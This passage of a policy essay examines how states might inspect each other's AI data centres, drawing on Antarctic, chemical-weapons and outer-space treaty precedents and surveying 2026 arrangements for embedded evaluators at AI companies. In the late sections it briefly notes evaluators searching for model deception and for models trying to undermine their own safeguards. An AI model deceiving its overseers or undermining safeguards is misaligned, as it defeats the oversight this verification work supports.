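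*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the New START treaty between the United States and Russia as a precedent because it provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and focused on counting specific hardware. Before the pandemic, all the Antarctic inspecting states together carried out about 1.3 inspections a year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. At the Antarctic rate of eight site visits a year, inspectors would need more than 60 years to visit them all once, although not all of them hold accelerators.

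Inspectors can also visit only the sites they know about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 accelerators with the H100's performance, but may miss smaller sites. A site just below that size could therefore go undetected while holding about as many accelerators as the 5 per cent error at Colossus. Satellite images may also not show whether a data centre contains accelerators or ordinary servers. Epoch AI's catalogue of large facilities, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covered only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, though it did not try to include small sites.

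Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. This should work well for new accelerators, but it cannot account for those that left the factory before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if dangerous models came to need less computing, finding hidden accelerators would be the first part of an agreement to fail. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and excludes consumer graphics chips, so the task may be harder than they describe.

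## On what terms states might open AI facilities to each other

All the methods for checking a data centre require the host government to admit foreigners or their equipment. The governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty let in each other's inspectors because they gave up little by doing so. The owners of AI data centres would give up far more under the same arrangement, so they would probably insist on different terms.

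### Why the Antarctic bargain was cheap

Article IV froze the territorial claims, so a government that admits an inspector concedes nothing about who owns the land. Most stations hold little that a visitor would want to steal. National programmes run most of them, so the government that signed the treaty can tell the station leader to open the doors.

No court enforces the treaty, but the states that inspect most also have stations that others can inspect. If American inspectors had copied private files at a Soviet station in 1964, Soviet officials could have done the same at McMurdo. A government that turned inspectors away would also find it hard to complain when others refused its own.

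Unlike Antarctic stations, AI data centres stand on recognised national territory, where a foreign official needs permission to enter and has no immunity unless a treaty grants it. Most of the largest belong to companies, which owned 80 per cent of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' 2025 data, up from 40 per cent in 2019. A government usually needs a law to make a company admit foreign inspectors, and legislators may attach conditions. When the United States wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention into domestic law in 1998, Congress required a warrant where a site's owner refused entry. It also let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain.

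Few states could take part as equals, since in the same data the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power and China 15 per cent. Antarctic inspections have continued when some governments quarrelled because many others could still inspect. An AI agreement that depended on two countries would stop working as soon as they quarrelled.

### What each side would give up

An AI company's most valuable secret is the weights of its best model. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card smaller than a fingernail. An inspector walking past the racks could not copy them without a connection to the network, so the host would have to prevent one. It would probably ban phones and cameras and search the inspectors' equipment for anything they might leave behind.

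Ordinary facts about a site can also be secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing and training among the material the company cannot publish, because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. An inspector who counted the accelerators and traced the cables would learn some of this information.

American officials would worry most about losing their lead. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, argued in November 2026 that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official with this view would see each Chinese visit to an American data centre as help for a competitor.

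China would have a different reason to refuse. Washington restricts the chips that Chinese companies may buy, and that month it extended the restrictions to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was building its own, and that it was probably many years behind. American inspectors who counted accelerators by type in China would find out whether he was right. They would also see any banned American chips, and Washington could use the count to decide which restrictions to tighten next. Counting accelerators is the most reliable check inspectors can make at a data centre, and it might well be the one China objects to most.

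Both governments may also have military customers in commercial data centres. If they exempted the halls that serve their armed forces from inspection, a government that intended to cheat would put its banned work there.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives foreign inspectors access to private factories inside member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons employs the inspectors and sends them on routine visits to sites that states have declared. Under Article IX, any member may also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host may not refuse.

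The negotiators made this tolerable through managed access, which lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. The host may also limit the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals or their traces are present. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion in some other way.

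Some of these measures would work well in a data centre. Inspectors can count accelerators and check their identifiers with the screens off, and they would sample racks at random anyway. Logging off the computers would prevent any check on workloads, however, because the evidence is in the computers. A chemist can swab a covered machine and test for nerve agent without learning what else the factory makes, but computing leaves no residue that inspectors could test in the same way.

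The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would serve the same purpose as the swab, because inspectors would receive only the test results. A simpler version is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where auditors can examine a company's material without taking it away. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Carly Tryens, writing for the auditing group AVERI, who calls the enclave a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing". She points out that rules on auditing require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. A company and its auditor can settle that in a contract, but two rival governments would each have to trust the enclave's hardware and software, and neither would want the other to build them.

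No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accuser has to name a site and explain its suspicion, which may expose its intelligence sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state looks innocent and may retaliate with a request of its own. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, the United Kingdom blamed Russia and invited experts from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to Britain to identify the poison, but did not ask for an inspection in Russia. The threat of a challenge may still have deterred some states, though nobody can measure that.

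Antarctic inspections are easier to start because a state can inspect without accusing anyone. States would probably use a treaty on data centres more if most visits were routine and challenge inspections were kept for exceptional cases.

### Visits on the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 borrowed heavily from the Antarctic Treaty. It reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, and Article XII opens all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles there to other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that both sides can consult and protect the crew and its work.

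No state has used Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, since nobody has yet built a lasting station on the Moon. Its phrase "on a basis of reciprocity" leaves open whether a state without a station there could demand to see another state's. If a treaty on data centres used the same phrase, countries with few accelerators might have no right to inspect, although models trained elsewhere would affect them too.

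Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to other states, but it does not cover Earth orbit, where both superpowers already had spy satellites in 1967. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but gives no state a right to examine another's satellite. The negotiators agreed to open access only where no state had anything to hide yet. Governments may similarly find it easier to agree to open a new data centre, such as a jointly owned neutral one, before it is built than to open those that already hold secrets.

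| | Antarctic Treaty, Article VII | Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Outer Space Treaty, Article XII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Nationals of the inspecting state | International staff, with an observer from the accuser if the host agrees | Representatives of other parties |
| Notice | None for a particular visit | At least 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours before entry | Reasonable advance notice |
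| Shielding of secrets | No provision | Allowed, if the host shows compliance in another way | No provision |
| Who can stop a visit | Nobody | Three-quarters of the Executive Council | No provision |
| Use | 60 inspections by February 2020 | None | None |

### Choices in a treaty on data centres

**Inspectors.** The United States insisted on national inspection teams in the 1959 Antarctic Treaty so that no other government could block them. At a data centre, the host would reasonably suspect a rival's national inspectors of spying. International inspectors would worry the host less, but the inspecting state would have to trust their competence and loyalty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can object in advance to individuals on the organisation's list of inspectors, but not once an inspection is under way. The Antarctic Treaty gives hosts no such right. Some version of that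 right seems unavoidable if inspectors are to enter rooms where model weights are stored.

The host of a challenge inspection may have five days between the first warning and the inspectors' entry to the site, though it must start logging departing vehicles much sooner. That much notice would be tolerable for counting accelerators, since the log would show a large removal. It would be useless for catching a workload, which an operator can stop in minutes, and even an hour's warning would be too long. Rules on workloads would therefore need records or permanent sensors rather than surprise inspections.

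Equal inspection quotas would give unequal coverage if one country had more sites than the other. Suppose the United States had 100 sites and China 20, roughly in line with their shares of computing power, and each could make ten visits a year. The United States could inspect half of China's sites each year, while China could inspect a tenth of the American ones. To inspect half, China would need 50 visits, five times as many as the United States. The two governments would have to choose between equal numbers of visits, which would favor the United States, and equal coverage, which would favor China.

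No Antarctic body can declare a breach without consensus, which includes the accused state. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can vote, so they can reach a formal finding over the accused state's objections. In April 2021, members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights after investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. Such a voting rule would be hard to copy in an AI treaty whose two most important members could each threaten to leave. A panel of technical experts could at least publish a finding of fact, for instance that a site held 5,000 undeclared accelerators, and leave governments to decide how to respond.

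### Whether governments would agree

Those who think mutual access is feasible can point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under it, Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent 13 years watching the gates of a plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the private American company Hercules, while American inspectors did the same at a missile plant in Votkinsk. The inspectors checked what left each plant but had no general right to move around inside, so both governments got the evidence they needed without giving each other full access.

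Hosts would have to reveal less than under an inspection right modelled on Article VII, because inspectors can count accelerators or check that machines are off without access to the model weights. Governments that fear losing control of AI systems have an interest in such checks whether or not they are on good terms with each other.

Recent events support the sceptics. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Any serious limit on AI accelerators would also reduce the income that companies earn from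 them every day, whereas nuclear treaties limited weapons that their owners hoped never to use.

The disagreement is over whether each government fears the other's unchecked AI more than it fears the other's inspectors. By 1987, Washington and Moscow had spent decades worrying about a nuclear war that neither could win. Trump describes AI as "almost completely good", and a government with that view has little reason to accept foreign officials in its data centres. A serious AI disaster could quickly change that. Without one, it seems governments could agree to limited counting at agreed sites but not to a right to enter any room at any time.

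### Outside access at the end of 2026

No arrangement announced by late November 2026 lets officials of one state into another state's AI facilities. Most of the new access goes to private organisations that companies invite in.

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot from 16 February to 16 March in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Four competitors that would not show their models to each other showed them to the same outsider, and an international inspectorate would have to work the same way. But all four companies are American, and METR had no government backing.

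In September Anthropic went further and promised to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. By 15 October it had begun giving such access to a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators should be independent of the company they evaluate and hold no shares in it.

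Payment is a weak point. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In Antarctica, governments pay for their own inspectors' trips, so the host has no financial influence over them.

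Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

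The terms for Apollo are the most detailed and amount to managed access by contract. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

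Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI removes evidence from a report, Apollo can tell readers how the gap affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. That gives OpenAI a good deal of control, but a formal confirmation also commits OpenAI to an answer. At Jang Bogo in 2020, a similar rule would have made South Korea confirm in writing whether any military personnel supported the station.

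Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He points out that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. His criticism of the terms is fair, because employees can speak to colleagues without the company's permission and Antarctic inspectors need not limit a visit to agreed topics.

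The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large American companies signed the accord at the White House on 29 September. They promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and involves no foreign government, and the companies still largely decide what outsiders may see and publish.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can examine an American or Chinese model without asking the American or Chinese government, because the company wants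 to sell in Europe.

The European Commission's power to evaluate AI under the AI Act isn't reciprocal, and it covers models rather than buildings. The article on evaluations does not mention entering a data centre, and the Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release since 2024, but only because the companies agreed.

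The South China Morning Post (2026) reported in May that Beijing had confirmed a formal dialogue on AI with the United States after Trump's state visit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 10 November that Bessent wanted the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Neither step would require a government to let anyone into a data centre.

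Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, and the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, but he did not mention inspections. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

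Visiting a data centre would do little to verify that promise. People make or approve military decisions in command posts, and an inspector would have to be present during an operation to see whether a human being took part. The peaceful-use rule has a similar problem, but the Antarctic Treaty at least gave governments a right to inspect.

The meeting also took place amid considerable distrust. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described friction over the new chip restrictions and an alleged Chinese spying case linked to the American chip company Nvidia. Beijing calls the spying allegation a smear. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
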